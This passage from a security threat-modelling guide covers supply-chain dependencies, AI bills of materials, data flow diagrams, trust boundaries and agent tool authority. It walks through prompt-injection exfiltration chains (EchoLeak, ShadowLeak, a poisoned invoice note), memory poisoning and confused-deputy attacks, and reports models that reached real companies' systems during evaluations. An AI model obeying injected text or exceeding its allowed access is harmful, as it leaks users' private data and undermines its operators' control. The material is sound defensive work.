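For each outside dependency, the team should also record whether it can change without notice and how they would find out. The team can trace most of these dependencies by following one request through the system and noting at each step whose software runs and who receives the data.

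| Dependency | Can it change without notice? | How the team would know |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Yes, if the application asks for a name that always points to the newest version | Log the version each response reports, and repeat a fixed set of test questions |
| Hosting provider | Yes: filters, hardware or location can change | Contract notices and the same test questions |
| Model gateway | Yes, if each build installs the newest release or a supplier runs it | Review every version change as a code change |
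| Libraries | Yes, including those that other libraries bring in | Compare the full list of installed versions between builds |
| Datasets | Yes, if the training job downloads them afresh | Compare the file's hash with the previous one |
| Tool servers | Yes: the owner can alter a tool or its description | Save the tool list and compare it daily |
| Sub-processors | Seldom, but the notice is easy to miss | Name one person to receive the notices |

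A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A model gateway is software that passes an application's requests to one or more model suppliers. It deserves special attention because it often holds the keys for all those suppliers.

A sub-processor is a company that a supplier passes its customers' personal data to. Under EU and UK data protection law, suppliers generally have to tell customers about new sub-processors in advance. The notice may go to whoever signed the contract, who may have since left the customer's organisation.

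Asking for a dated model version prevents many unexpected changes, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. The entry should include the withdrawal date if the supplier has published one. Developers can pin a library's version, which fixes the exact release that each build installs. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly.

### The Salesloft Drift compromise

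Drift, a product from the sales software company Salesloft, powers an AI chatbot on many corporate websites. Customers used OAuth tokens to give Drift access to their Salesforce databases. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens.

Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers copied records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and cloud access keys that would get them into other systems. The tokens let them in directly, so they did not need to manipulate the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

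Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations", according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The number of confirmed thefts may be lower.

The warnings came in stages. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). When Google published its warning on 26 August, Salesloft still indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Two days later, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the platform as potentially compromised. It had found that on 9 August the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace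 accounts.

One line in an asset list would have revealed this exposure:

| Asset | Where it lives | Who can change it | Property | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's token for Salesforce | Salesloft's systems | Salesloft, our Salesforce administrator | Confidentiality | A thief can copy every record the token opens |

The line would have given the customer a reason to reduce the token's permissions before the theft at Salesloft, though it would not have stopped the theft itself. Similar lines for Drift's other connections would have shown what else to revoke on 20 August. A list that covered only the chatbot's model and prompts would have missed the exposure. The entry for support cases also matters, because customers paste passwords into them.

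### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build used Trivy, and according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious releases followed the exposure of an API token through Trivy.

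The bad versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that they searched for cloud keys, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, according to the security company SOCRadar.

LiteLLM says the bad releases were available for about 40 minutes, but tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package during a window of more than five hours to check whether they were affected. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Automated builds can download the same package many times, so the number of victims is smaller. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the bad releases to be installed. A team could therefore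 install LiteLLM without knowing it, for instance through the agent framework CrewAI.

eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines may have been exposed, but notes that estimates vary considerably. SOCRadar attributes that exposure to five days of collection that began with Trivy, so the LiteLLM packages can't account for all of it. Some stolen keys reportedly still worked nearly five months later. In TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont says he found valid keys even though the organisation insisted it had replaced them.

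In this case, the useful line is the one for the gateway, which would read: "LiteLLM, installed by our agent framework, newest version at every build, runs on a machine that holds cloud keys and the database password." The answer to "can it change without notice?" is yes. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because it used pinned dependencies. Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have avoided these two versions, although urgent security fixes need an exception. The build scanner also needs a line, even if it seems to be outside the AI system, because a compromised scanner can read whatever secrets the build gives it.

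### What an AI bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX.

CycloneDX has a component type for machine learning models. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* lists a speech model's publisher and version, names the older model it derives from, and links to a model card, a document that describes the model. The format can also hold the card's contents, including the model's parameters and considerations for its use, as HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard* shows. SPDX has had similar features since version 3.0, which added one profile for AI models and another for datasets. A team can accept either format if its scanning software can read it.

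The current official guidance on the contents comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published a set of minimum elements on 12 May. It arranges them in seven clusters:

- metadata about the bill itself, including its author, date and signature;
- the system as a whole, including its components and data flows;
- models, with their version, producer, hash, training methods and licence;
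- datasets, with their origin, sensitivity and licence;
- the software and hardware that the system runs on;
- security controls, certifications and known vulnerabilities;
- measures of security and operational performance.

According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, the elements are not mandatory and supplement the general requirements for an SBOM. ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops. The joint guide to agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refers buyers to the 2025 edition of the general requirements, but CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated them on 29 July.

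For a closed hosted model, much of the bill depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose. The shop can't calculate a hash for model A because it doesn't have the file. The G7 group tells authors to enter "unknown" in that case, and also when a producer gives no version. The training data may appear only as a general description. The bill therefore can't prove that the supplier still runs the same model under the same name, or show what was in its training data. The shop's repeated test questions have a better chance of detecting a change. Hashes are more useful for models the shop downloads and runs itself, because they can confirm that a file is the one the producer published, although they don't show that the model is safe.

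Completeness scores need similar caution. The OWASP GenAI Security Project offers a free generator that collects a model's published information, writes a CycloneDX file and scores how well the model is documented. A harmful model could still score well if its documentation is thorough.

A bill of materials would have helped with LiteLLM, because a team could have searched all its applications for the two version numbers. The bill would have needed to include indirect dependencies and describe the finished build, since a list made from source code may not show which version was installed. It might still have omitted Trivy, which ran during the build and wasn't part of the application. With Drift, a bill might have listed the connection to Salesforce, but the G7 elements have no field for who holds a token or what it gives access to. They also omit an agent's level of autonomy, which the group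 considered but decided not to make a separate element.

The team should ask suppliers for a bill and attach it to the asset list, but it can start the analysis without one.

### How much detail a first pass needs

An entry needs all five fields if any of these is true:

- someone outside the team can change it or add to it;
- it contains personal data or a credential that opens another system;
- its failure alone could break an entry on the "never do" list.

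Everything else needs only a name and an owner. The support agent's inventory needs full entries for reviews, help articles, the refund function, model A and every key or token. The web page's design files don't need a full entry, and neither does the evaluation set unless its results automatically decide whether a new version goes live.

Hundreds of libraries meet the first condition, but they can share one full entry that links to the list of installed versions. A library gets its own entry if it handles credentials, as a gateway does. Other assets can share an entry if they are in the same place, the same people can change them, and their failure would have the same result.

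If more than about 20 entries still need full detail, the scope probably covers more than one task. A list with no credentials and no suppliers is almost certainly incomplete. As with the register, the team can enter "unknown" and move on if it names someone to find out.

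## Drawing the data flows and trust boundaries

The asset list records the parts of the system and who can change them. The data flow diagram adds how data moves between those parts. For a system built on a language model, the team mainly needs to find out whose text can reach the model and where the model's output can go. A whiteboard is good enough for the first version.

### The drawing procedure

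1. Write down one real request, such as "My parcel arrived damaged, please refund order 4417", and draw the customer who sends it.
2. Have the developer name every piece of code that handles the request, in order. Draw each one as a process and connect them with arrows.
3. Follow the request to every effect. An effect is anything that remains, or that someone has received, once the conversation is over, such as a payment, an email, a log entry or a note in memory.
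4. Add whatever reaches the model without the customer sending it: the system prompt, retrieved documents, memory and the results of tool calls.
5. Add triggers that start the system with no request at all, for example a nightly job that reopens unresolved refunds.
6. Label each arrow with who can write its content and who can read it.
7. Draw the trust boundaries.

The developers' existing architecture drawing is more useful as a later check for services the team forgot than as a starting point.

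Prompt assembly needs its own process in the diagram. Developers often draw a single arrow from the website to the model, which leaves nowhere to show the other text that enters the prompt. With a separate process, each arrow into it shows a source of text that the model will read, and the team can go through them one at a time. The assembly code may be hard to find, because it is often spread over several files or inside an agent framework. If the developer isn't sure what it joins together, the quickest way to find out is to print one complete prompt from a test conversation.

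The tool runner, the code that carries out tool requests, also needs its own process in the diagram, because the team can put a check there before the call goes out. Beginners tend to draw the arrow to the tool but forget the one that carries the result back to prompt assembly. That result, like an email, can contain text written by a stranger.

For the shop's refund task, the main labels might look like this:

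| Flow | Who can write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message to the website | Any customer | The shop |
| System prompt to prompt assembly | Five developers | Assume any customer |
| Help articles to prompt assembly | Content staff, search supplier | Anyone |
| Product reviews to prompt assembly | Any customer | Anyone |
| Order record to prompt assembly | Order service, and the customer who typed the delivery note | That customer, shop staff |
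| Prompt to model A | Everyone above | Model supplier |
| Tool request to the tool runner | Everyone above, through the model | The shop, logging supplier |
| Refund to the payment service | Everyone above, within the limits in the refund code | Payment service, customer |
| Reply to the customer's browser | Everyone above, through the model | The customer, and any website from which the reply loads an image |
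| Conversation to the logs | Everyone above | Logging supplier, customer service staff |

"Who can write it" covers anyone who chooses any part of the content. People often answer with the name of a program, as in "the order service writes the order record". The facilitator should keep asking until the answer is a person or an organisation. In this example, the facilitator would learn that customers can write anything in the delivery note field.

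The diagram of a predictive model is simpler but may have an extra loop. In the shop's fraud model, the payment record goes to the model and the score goes to the code that blocks cards. The outcome of each payment also goes into the data store that the shop uses to train the next version. If training is in scope, the team should draw that loop and list the people making payments among those who can add to the training data.

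### Where the boundaries go

Most teams already know to draw trust boundaries at the edge of the network, between tenants (the separate areas that a cloud service gives to each customer organisation) and between user roles. These still belong in the diagram, but they are not enough for an AI system. They show where data is or who is asking for it, but a prompt injection depends on who wrote the text.

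Suppose a supplier emails an invoice to the shop on Monday, and on Friday an employee asks the staff assistant to summarise the week's mail. The email crossed the network boundary when it arrived and has been in the shop's own mailbox since then. The mailbox and the assistant belong to the same tenant, and the employee is allowed to read the message. When the assistant retrieves the email, the data flow crosses none of the three boundaries, even though it brings an outsider's text to the model.

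The team can cover such cases by adding boundaries in these places:

- around prompt assembly, where text from different writers comes together;
- between the model and the tool runner, where the model's text turns into an action;
- between memory and the current conversation, since an earlier user may have written the notes;
- between the output and whatever displays or forwards it, including the customer's browser;
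- around each supplier that receives prompts, documents or logs.

Each line also needs a few words explaining why it is there. Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, found that people use trust boundaries for three purposes: to separate levels of privilege, to show which parts they assume an attacker can't reach, and to show which run on the same network or premises. A reader who mistakes one meaning for another may put a check in the wrong place. The Shostack + Friends Blog recommended the paper and asked readers what the term meant to them, so the confusion is not limited to beginners. A label such as "different writers" or "different owner" is enough to prevent this confusion.

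The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure for systems with agents, lists seven checks for each arrow that crosses a trust boundary: who the caller is, what the caller may do, whether the input is valid, whether the output is safely encoded, and whether there is encryption, a rate limit and a log entry. It also includes a check on whether an agent carries the user's identity across the boundary. This check is particularly useful for the shop because its support agent uses one shared service account, so the order service receives the same caller identity whether customer X or customer Y is typing.

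MAESTRO's suggested zones are less helpful for placing trust boundaries. They group agent frameworks and business logic in one "application zone", so a team that copied them could end up with no boundary between prompt assembly, which handles the customer's text, and the code that pays refunds.

### A marking rule for untrusted content

Standard diagrams do not show where text can act as an instruction. Sion and colleagues point out that they make no distinction between data that a program treats as data and data that it treats as code, and use SQL injection as an example. A team can add the distinction with a red pen:

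1. Mark every flow whose content someone outside the system's control can write, even in part.
2. When a marked flow enters a data store, mark the flows that bring that content back out.
3. When a marked flow enters prompt assembly, mark the prompt and everything the model then produces. This includes the reply, the choice of tool, the values passed to the tool, notes for memory and messages to other agents.
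4. Keep the mark when another model summarises, translates or filters the content.
5. Remove the mark only where ordinary code restricts the content to values that would all be acceptable if an attacker had chosen them.

The third step is necessary because nobody can reliably tell which part of the prompt led to which part of the output. If a product review in the prompt contains an attacker's instructions, those instructions may have caused the refund request, even if the request looks normal.

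In the shop's table, the customer's message, the reviews and the order record start with a red mark. The system prompt and the help articles don't, provided the scope statement lists the search supplier as trusted. The full prompt then gets a mark, as do the four flows that follow it, so eight of the ten flows end up marked red.

The shop might remove the mark from the refund. If the refund code accepts only the signed-in customer's orders and never pays more than the order cost, the worst an attacker can do through this flow is get a refund for a parcel that arrived undamaged. The product owner decides whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the mark stays and the refund needs another check.

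Memory makes the second step more important than it may seem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. It also cites an attack that plants entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with a reported success rate of 98.2%. This is a research result, and the rate for any given product could be much lower. But a team that erased the marks at the end of each conversation would miss this route from one session to another.

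Almost everything turns red under this rule, so it rarely separates a safe model from an unsafe one. It is more useful for finding where the checks have to go, because the team can ignore most red arrows and look at those that end in an action or reach an outside reader. In the shop, these are the refund, the reply and any email. The team can also use the rule to compare designs. If the shop stopped putting product reviews into the prompt for refund requests, strangers would lose one way of influencing another customer's conversation, and the change would have little downside.

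The objection is stronger when an outsider controls only a small, restricted part of the input. A star rating from 1 to 5 can't contain an instruction. The fifth step removes the rating's mark if code rejects any other value and the shop doesn't mind which of the five a stranger picks. If a rating of 1 automatically triggers a refund, the shop does mind, so the mark stays. The fraud model's score also keeps its mark, because fraudsters choose the payment amounts.

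The reader labels help the team find leaks. Anything in the prompt may turn up in the output, so the team compares who is allowed to read each source with who can read each output. The order record is meant for one customer and the shop's staff, but the reply can also reach any website it loads an image from, and an attacker might own that website. A leak is possible wherever an output has a reader who shouldn't see one of its sources. If the output is also red, an outsider may be able to cause the leak deliberately.

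### Eight boundaries in a healthcare assistant

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) defines eight trust boundaries in a representative design for an assistant that answers medical questions, looks up patient records and uses outside services such as translators. They are shown here with their nearest equivalents in the shop.

| Boundary in the healthcare assistant | Nearest equivalent in the shop |
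|---|---|
| User | The customer and their browser |
| Healthcare platform | The order service and its database |
| External resources | The hosted search service |
| Orchestrator | Prompt assembly and the tool runner |
| LLM interaction | The exchange with model A |
| External communication | Connections to suppliers, and outgoing email |
| Model management | Choosing and updating the model version |
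| Data logging | The conversation logs |

This list is good for checking a first diagram, mainly because of its last two entries. Teams that follow a customer's request from beginning to end can easily forget who can change the model version or read the logs.

The researchers treated every flow that crosses a boundary as a potential attack path and assumed that flows inside a boundary were secure "due to mutual trust". This assumption saves a lot of work and is often reasonable for conventional parts that the same people run with the same privileges. But it is a poor assumption for the orchestrator, which coordinates the assistant's work. It contains a task executor that calls outside services, a data pipeline that stores intermediate results, and a task planner that prepares the prompts.

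Suppose the translation service returns a text with a hidden instruction. The text crosses a boundary when it enters the orchestrator, so an analyst checks that flow and passes it because the service is genuine and the connection is encrypted. The text then moves from the data pipeline to the task planner and into a prompt next to the doctor's question. The analyst would skip the flow from the pipeline to the planner because it lies inside the boundary. Trust between those two components may well be justified, but it doesn't extend to the text, which came from the translation service.

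Nagaraja and Bahsi include an example of this kind of attack, in which a hidden instruction in an outside source leads the model to recommend a drug the patient should not take. Their method also uses attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps, to follow attacks across several components. This may catch what the assumption leaves out, but a beginner who copies only the eight boundaries and the assumption wouldn't have this second check.

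In their companion paper on the same assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi write that an attacker must compromise the orchestration workflow before poisoning shared memory. That is hard to reconcile with the attack Chu cites, which needs only ordinary queries, unless sending such queries counts as compromising the workflow.

Under the marking rule, a team can skip a flow inside a boundary only if the flow has no red mark. The team examines a red flow as it would any flow that crosses a boundary. If red and unmarked flows meet inside a zone, the team draws another boundary where they meet. In the healthcare assistant, that boundary would go around the part of the task planner that builds the prompt.

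### EchoLeak as a set of flows

Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an organisation's email and documents. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an outside attacker could extract sensitive data from an employee's Copilot session without the employee doing anything, and the advisory, CVE-2025-32711, came out on 11 June 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of flows that each look ordinary: an incoming email, access to the organisation's content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send data out.

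| Flow | Who can write it | Who can read it | What the team would mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside email to the employee's mailbox | Anyone who has the address | The employee | Untrusted content enters a data store |
| Retrieved email to the model's input | The outside sender | Copilot | Untrusted content enters prompt assembly |
| Other company content to the model's input | Mostly colleagues | People with permission | Private data joins the same prompt |
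| Copilot's output to the code that displays it | The outside sender, through the model | The employee | The output is open to influence |
| Outgoing request, through an approved Microsoft service, to the attacker's server | The outside sender, through the model | The attacker | Private data reaches an outsider |

A diagram with only a network boundary would have marked the email's arrival and perhaps the outgoing request. It would have missed the point where the attacker's text was combined with the private data, because both flows into the model's input are inside the customer's own Microsoft environment. A boundary around prompt assembly makes that point visible.

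The outgoing request is the easiest flow to get wrong. Copilot could contact only certain addresses, but the attack used one of them, a Microsoft service that passed the request on to the attacker's server. A team could have drawn an arrow to that service, marked it "approved" and missed the attacker's server. The team should follow each outgoing flow until it reaches someone who can read it, even when the first stop belongs to a trusted company.

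The case doesn't prove that a team would have found EchoLeak in advance, because the right crossings are easy to find once an attack has been published. Microsoft's Copilot had a filter for prompt injections and a mechanism for removing links, and no diagram would have revealed that an attack could get past both, as EchoLeak did. The case does support keeping the red mark on content that has passed through a filter, because a team that removed it there would have considered the rest of the chain safe.

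Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both assessed that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service and reported no known exploitation of customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar chain called ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden instructions led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside web address. OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims. The request that sent the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the victim's browser or company network. When a supplier runs the agent, the team should therefore draw an outgoing arrow from the supplier's systems as well as from the team's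 own.

### Checking the drawing against the running system

The first drawing shows what the people in the room believe about the system. Someone then has to check it against what the system does, which usually takes one developer half a day. There is little published guidance on how to do this for a language model, and the procedure below relies on ordinary engineering practice.

The developer starts with traces of real requests. A trace records one request's path, including the full prompt each time the model ran, each tool call and each result. Five traces are enough for a first check: an ordinary refund, a long conversation, a conversation with an attachment, a failed tool call and a scheduled run. Traces contain personal data, so it is better to collect them from a test account than from a customer's. The developer then matches every passage in the prompts to the arrow in the drawing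 that shows how it got there. If a passage has no arrow, the drawing is incomplete. The developer checks failed tool calls carefully because error messages often repeat part of the input.

Traces only show what happened on those five occasions. To look for other routes, the developer can put a different harmless phrase into each field that an outsider can fill in, such as the delivery note, the customer's name or a review, then search the prompts and logs for each phrase. If the phrase from the name field turns up in a prompt and the diagram has no arrow from that field to the prompt, the team has found an unrecorded route for untrusted content.

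Next comes the configuration. The developer exports four lists from the live system and compares them with the diagram:

- the tools that the application offers to the model;
- the document sources in the search index;
- the scheduled jobs and other triggers;
- the outside addresses that the system may contact.

If an item is on a list but not in the diagram, the diagram is missing an arrow. An item in the diagram but on none of the lists may be a planned feature or a control that nobody has built yet. MAESTRO has a separate phase for comparing planned controls with the source code, and records each control as implemented, in progress, identified or deliberately left out. Writing this status next to every control in the diagram prevents people from relying on a check that doesn't exist.

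Finally, the team tests egress, the traffic that leaves the system. From the machine where the tools run, a tester tries to reach a web address that the team owns but hasn't put on the approved list. The tester also tries to look up a name under that address, because name lookups can carry small amounts of data out even if the firewall blocks web traffic. Both attempts should fail. The tester then checks whether the chat window would load an image from the same address. Checking the receiving server's log is more reliable than watching the shop's own network, because the log also records requests from a supplier's machines.

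Egress tests matter most where everyone is sure there is no connection. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet through a testing partner's environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about the misconfiguration until extra monitoring detected it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

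If the checks reveal more than two or three missing arrows, the person who knows how the prompt is assembled was probably not at the drawing session. Inviting that person and redrawing the affected part is quicker than continuing to patch the diagram. The developer should compare the four lists again whenever the system gains a tool, a document source or a trigger.

### Whether diagrams help

Security teams have drawn data flow diagrams for decades, but researchers have only recently begun to test whether the diagrams improve the analysis, with mixed results so far.

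Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, asked 24 master's students at Hamburg University of Technology to answer six questions about a Java application made up of many small services. The questions included which other services a given service connects to, whether those connections use encryption, and which service handles authorisation. Each student did this twice, a week apart, with two similar applications. They had the source code and a short description in both sessions, and in one of them they also had a data flow diagram with security notes and references to the relevant lines of code.

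The students scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagram, compared with 4.79 without it, a statistically significant increase of 41%. They took about the same time, 35 minutes with the diagram and 34 without. The biggest gain was on the question about a service's connections, where the average score doubled. The students were no better at pointing to code that proved their answers. They scored 2.71 out of 9 on this with the diagram and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who used the code references in most of the tasks were much better at pointing to proof than those who didn't, though they may have been the more careful students.

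The experiment measured how well the students understood a system, not how well they could find threats to it. The students also did not draw the diagrams themselves. A software tool had produced them from the code, and the researchers used them when preparing the correct answers, so they were more accurate than a beginner's first attempt is likely to be.

The researchers found that the diagrams had no explicit way to show that a security measure was missing, and they consider this the hardest problem to solve. A team drawing a small diagram by hand can write "no check" next to an arrow.

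Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, studied the later step of validating threats. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and invented threats and asked which were valid. The students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, and some also had a data flow diagram. Adding the data flow diagram made no significant difference to their accuracy, even though participants considered data flow diagrams more useful when they also had a sequence diagram.

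The study can't show that a data flow diagram is worthless by itself, because the sequence diagram may have given the students most of the same information. The result is harder to dismiss after a further experiment with four groups, reported in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025), which tested data flow diagrams and advice from a language model. Participants did no better with some extra material than with none, and adding more made no improvement. The plan for that research, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), began with a pilot of 41 students and was to continue with practitioners. Mbaka's summary lists the use of students in most of the work as a limitation.

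Sion and colleagues ran no experiment. Theirs is a position paper, which uses a hospital information system to argue that data flow diagrams leave out four kinds of information:

- security measures and assumptions about attackers;
- what the data is, how sensitive it is, and whether a program treats it as code;
- protection that the system takes for granted from a lower layer, such as encryption of the connection;
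- where each part runs.

They want a richer notation for threat modelling, but accept that it would be harder to learn. *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020) describes the same conflict between adding meaning to the diagrams and keeping them simple enough for people to adopt. The labels and red marks described here are a compromise. They cover the second of the four gaps and part of the first, and a beginner can learn them in a few minutes. Nobody has tested whether they lead to better results.

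A diagram seems to help people work out how a system fits together, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps them judge whether a threat is real. These are different tasks, so the experiments don't contradict each other. The published experiments don't settle whether diagrams help with AI systems, because they used conventional software and mostly students, and nobody had to work out which outsiders could get text into a prompt.

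A team can test its finished diagram in 15 minutes by giving it to a colleague who wasn't at the drawing session. The team asks the colleague which outsiders can get text to the model, which flows can lead to a payment, and where data leaves the organisation. If an answer is wrong, the team redraws that part before anyone uses the diagram to look for threats.

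## Mapping what the system's agents and tools can do

The data flow diagram shows which flows end in an action, but not the limits on each action. An arrow labelled "refund" looks the same whether the payment service accepts refunds of up to £20 or up to £20,000. So the team also maps the agent's effective authority, which is everything the agent can in practice read, change or send, given its tools, their limits and the identities they run under.

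An agent can often do more than its list of tools suggests. A developer may describe a tool to the model as "look up the customer's order", while the service behind it returns any order to any program with the right key.

### The authority table

Each tool gets one row, or two if it can both read and write. These are five of the rows for the shop's support agent:

| Tool | Resource | Identity it runs under | Limits on parameters | Reversible? | Approval by a person? | Where the result goes |
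|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | All customers' orders | Shared service account | None | A leak is permanent | No | Prompt, logs |
| Pay a refund | Payment service | Shared service account | Never more than the order cost | Rarely | Above £50 | The card that paid, prompt, logs |
| Send an email | Mail service | Support mailbox | None | No | No | Any address |
| Change a delivery address | Orders awaiting dispatch | Shared service account | Must be a real address | Until the parcel leaves | No | Order database, courier |
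| Save a note | The agent's memory | Shared service account | 500 characters | Yes, if someone notices | No | Prompts in later conversations |

The entries should come from the live system, and the developer can check each limit with the same direct tests used for the "never do" list. If a rule exists only in the system prompt, the developer enters the limit as "none". An "unknown" counts as "none" until someone checks it.

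For the "reversible" column, the team should ask who can undo the action, how long they have, and whether the agent could destroy the means of undoing it, such as a backup.

The limits on parameters deserve the most attention. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the access controls on more than 20 agents that work on a large cloud network. The controls check the platform, the tool, the function, the parameters and the circumstances of each request. Most refusals came from the parameter check. Malik and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to "query devices" without further limits could list the whole network.

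### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a high-privilege agent that a low-privilege party tricks into acting on its behalf. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs show only a trusted agent's activity, which delays detection.

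An authority table would have shown that the minor tool's results went to an agent that could approve payments, but not that the tool was vulnerable.

The low-privilege party can be a user who asks for something beyond their own rights, or an outsider whose text the agent reads. The agent's identity affects these two cases differently. Suppose a buyer may approve payments of up to £5,000 and the finance director up to £500,000:

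| The agent acts under | Largest payment when a buyer uses it | Largest payment when the director uses it | Name in the payment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's identity | £5,000 | £500,000 | The user |
| A shared service account with full rights | £500,000 | £500,000 | An account that other programs also use |
| Its own identity, limited to £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | The agent |
| The user's identity and its own together | £5,000 | £10,000 | Both |

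If the agent acts under the user's identity, a buyer can't use it to exceed their own limit. This does little to stop a supplier who hides instructions in an invoice, because the agent has the director's full rights when the director asks it to read the invoice. The log would also attribute the resulting payment to the director, who never requested it.

The shared account is the worst choice. Every user gets the same high limit, and if someone steals the key, the organisation can't cancel it without interrupting every other program that uses it. Giving the agent its own identity makes the log clearer and caps the loss, but the buyer can still approve £5,000 too much.

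Checking each payment against both identities solves more of the problem. Malik and colleagues call this a compound identity. An agent may do only what the user's permissions, the agent's role and the current circumstances all allow. For example, a rule about circumstances might limit the agent to active incidents and at most ten devices.

The Microsoft engineers, who are assessing their own system, report no unauthorised changes in eight months at about 450 agent operations a day. Their agents couldn't change network infrastructure directly and had to pass such changes to fixed, tested workflows, so the result provides little evidence about agents that can make changes themselves. The method also requires the user to have an active session, which causes difficulties at night.

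The shop's application can send the signed-in customer's identity with each request, alongside the agent's own. A nightly job has no user, so it needs a separate identity with much narrower rights. Services should also check permissions on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a service checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a decision that is no longer valid.

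### How tools combine

Two tools can do harm together that neither could do alone. The support agent has 12 tools, which makes 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. The sequence matters because an agent that reads a customer's order and then sends an email can leak the order in that email, which it can't do if it sends the email first.

Most of these pairs don't need checking. Five of the tools bring in data: order lookup, review search, help article search, an attachment reader and a saved-note reader. Four change or send something: refunds, emails, address changes and new notes. The other three only calculate. That leaves at most 5 × 4 = 20 pairs that lead from a data source to an action. There would be fewer if one tool were in both groups, but a tool that can both read a mailbox and send from it needs its own check.

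For each pair, the team asks two questions:

- Could someone who writes the source's content cause the action?
- Could the action carry the source's content to someone who shouldn't read it?

The shop's help articles are public and only trusted staff can change them, so the four pairs that involve them can be left out of the review. The other 16 pairs are easier to review grouped by action, because the usual fix is to limit the action. For example, restricting which addresses can receive emails makes every pair that ends in an email safer.

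Checking tools only in pairs misses attacks that use longer chains. For example, a planted review can make the agent look up someone else's order and email it to a stranger, which takes all three tools. Reviews followed by email may look acceptable because reviews are public, and order lookup followed by email may look acceptable because customers often want their order details by email.

Twelve tools can form 1,320 ordered chains of three different tools, too many to check by hand. A safer shortcut is to assume that, within one session, any untrusted source can cause any action and any private source can leak through any action. This applies the three sorting questions to a session instead of a whole system.

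Memory extends a chain beyond one session. To find such links, the team checks the 20 pairs in reverse, from action to source, for any action that writes something a source later reads. In the shop, the note reader reads new notes, and order lookup reads changed addresses.

A series of permitted steps can also produce a forbidden result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so checking that request alone would reveal nothing wrong.

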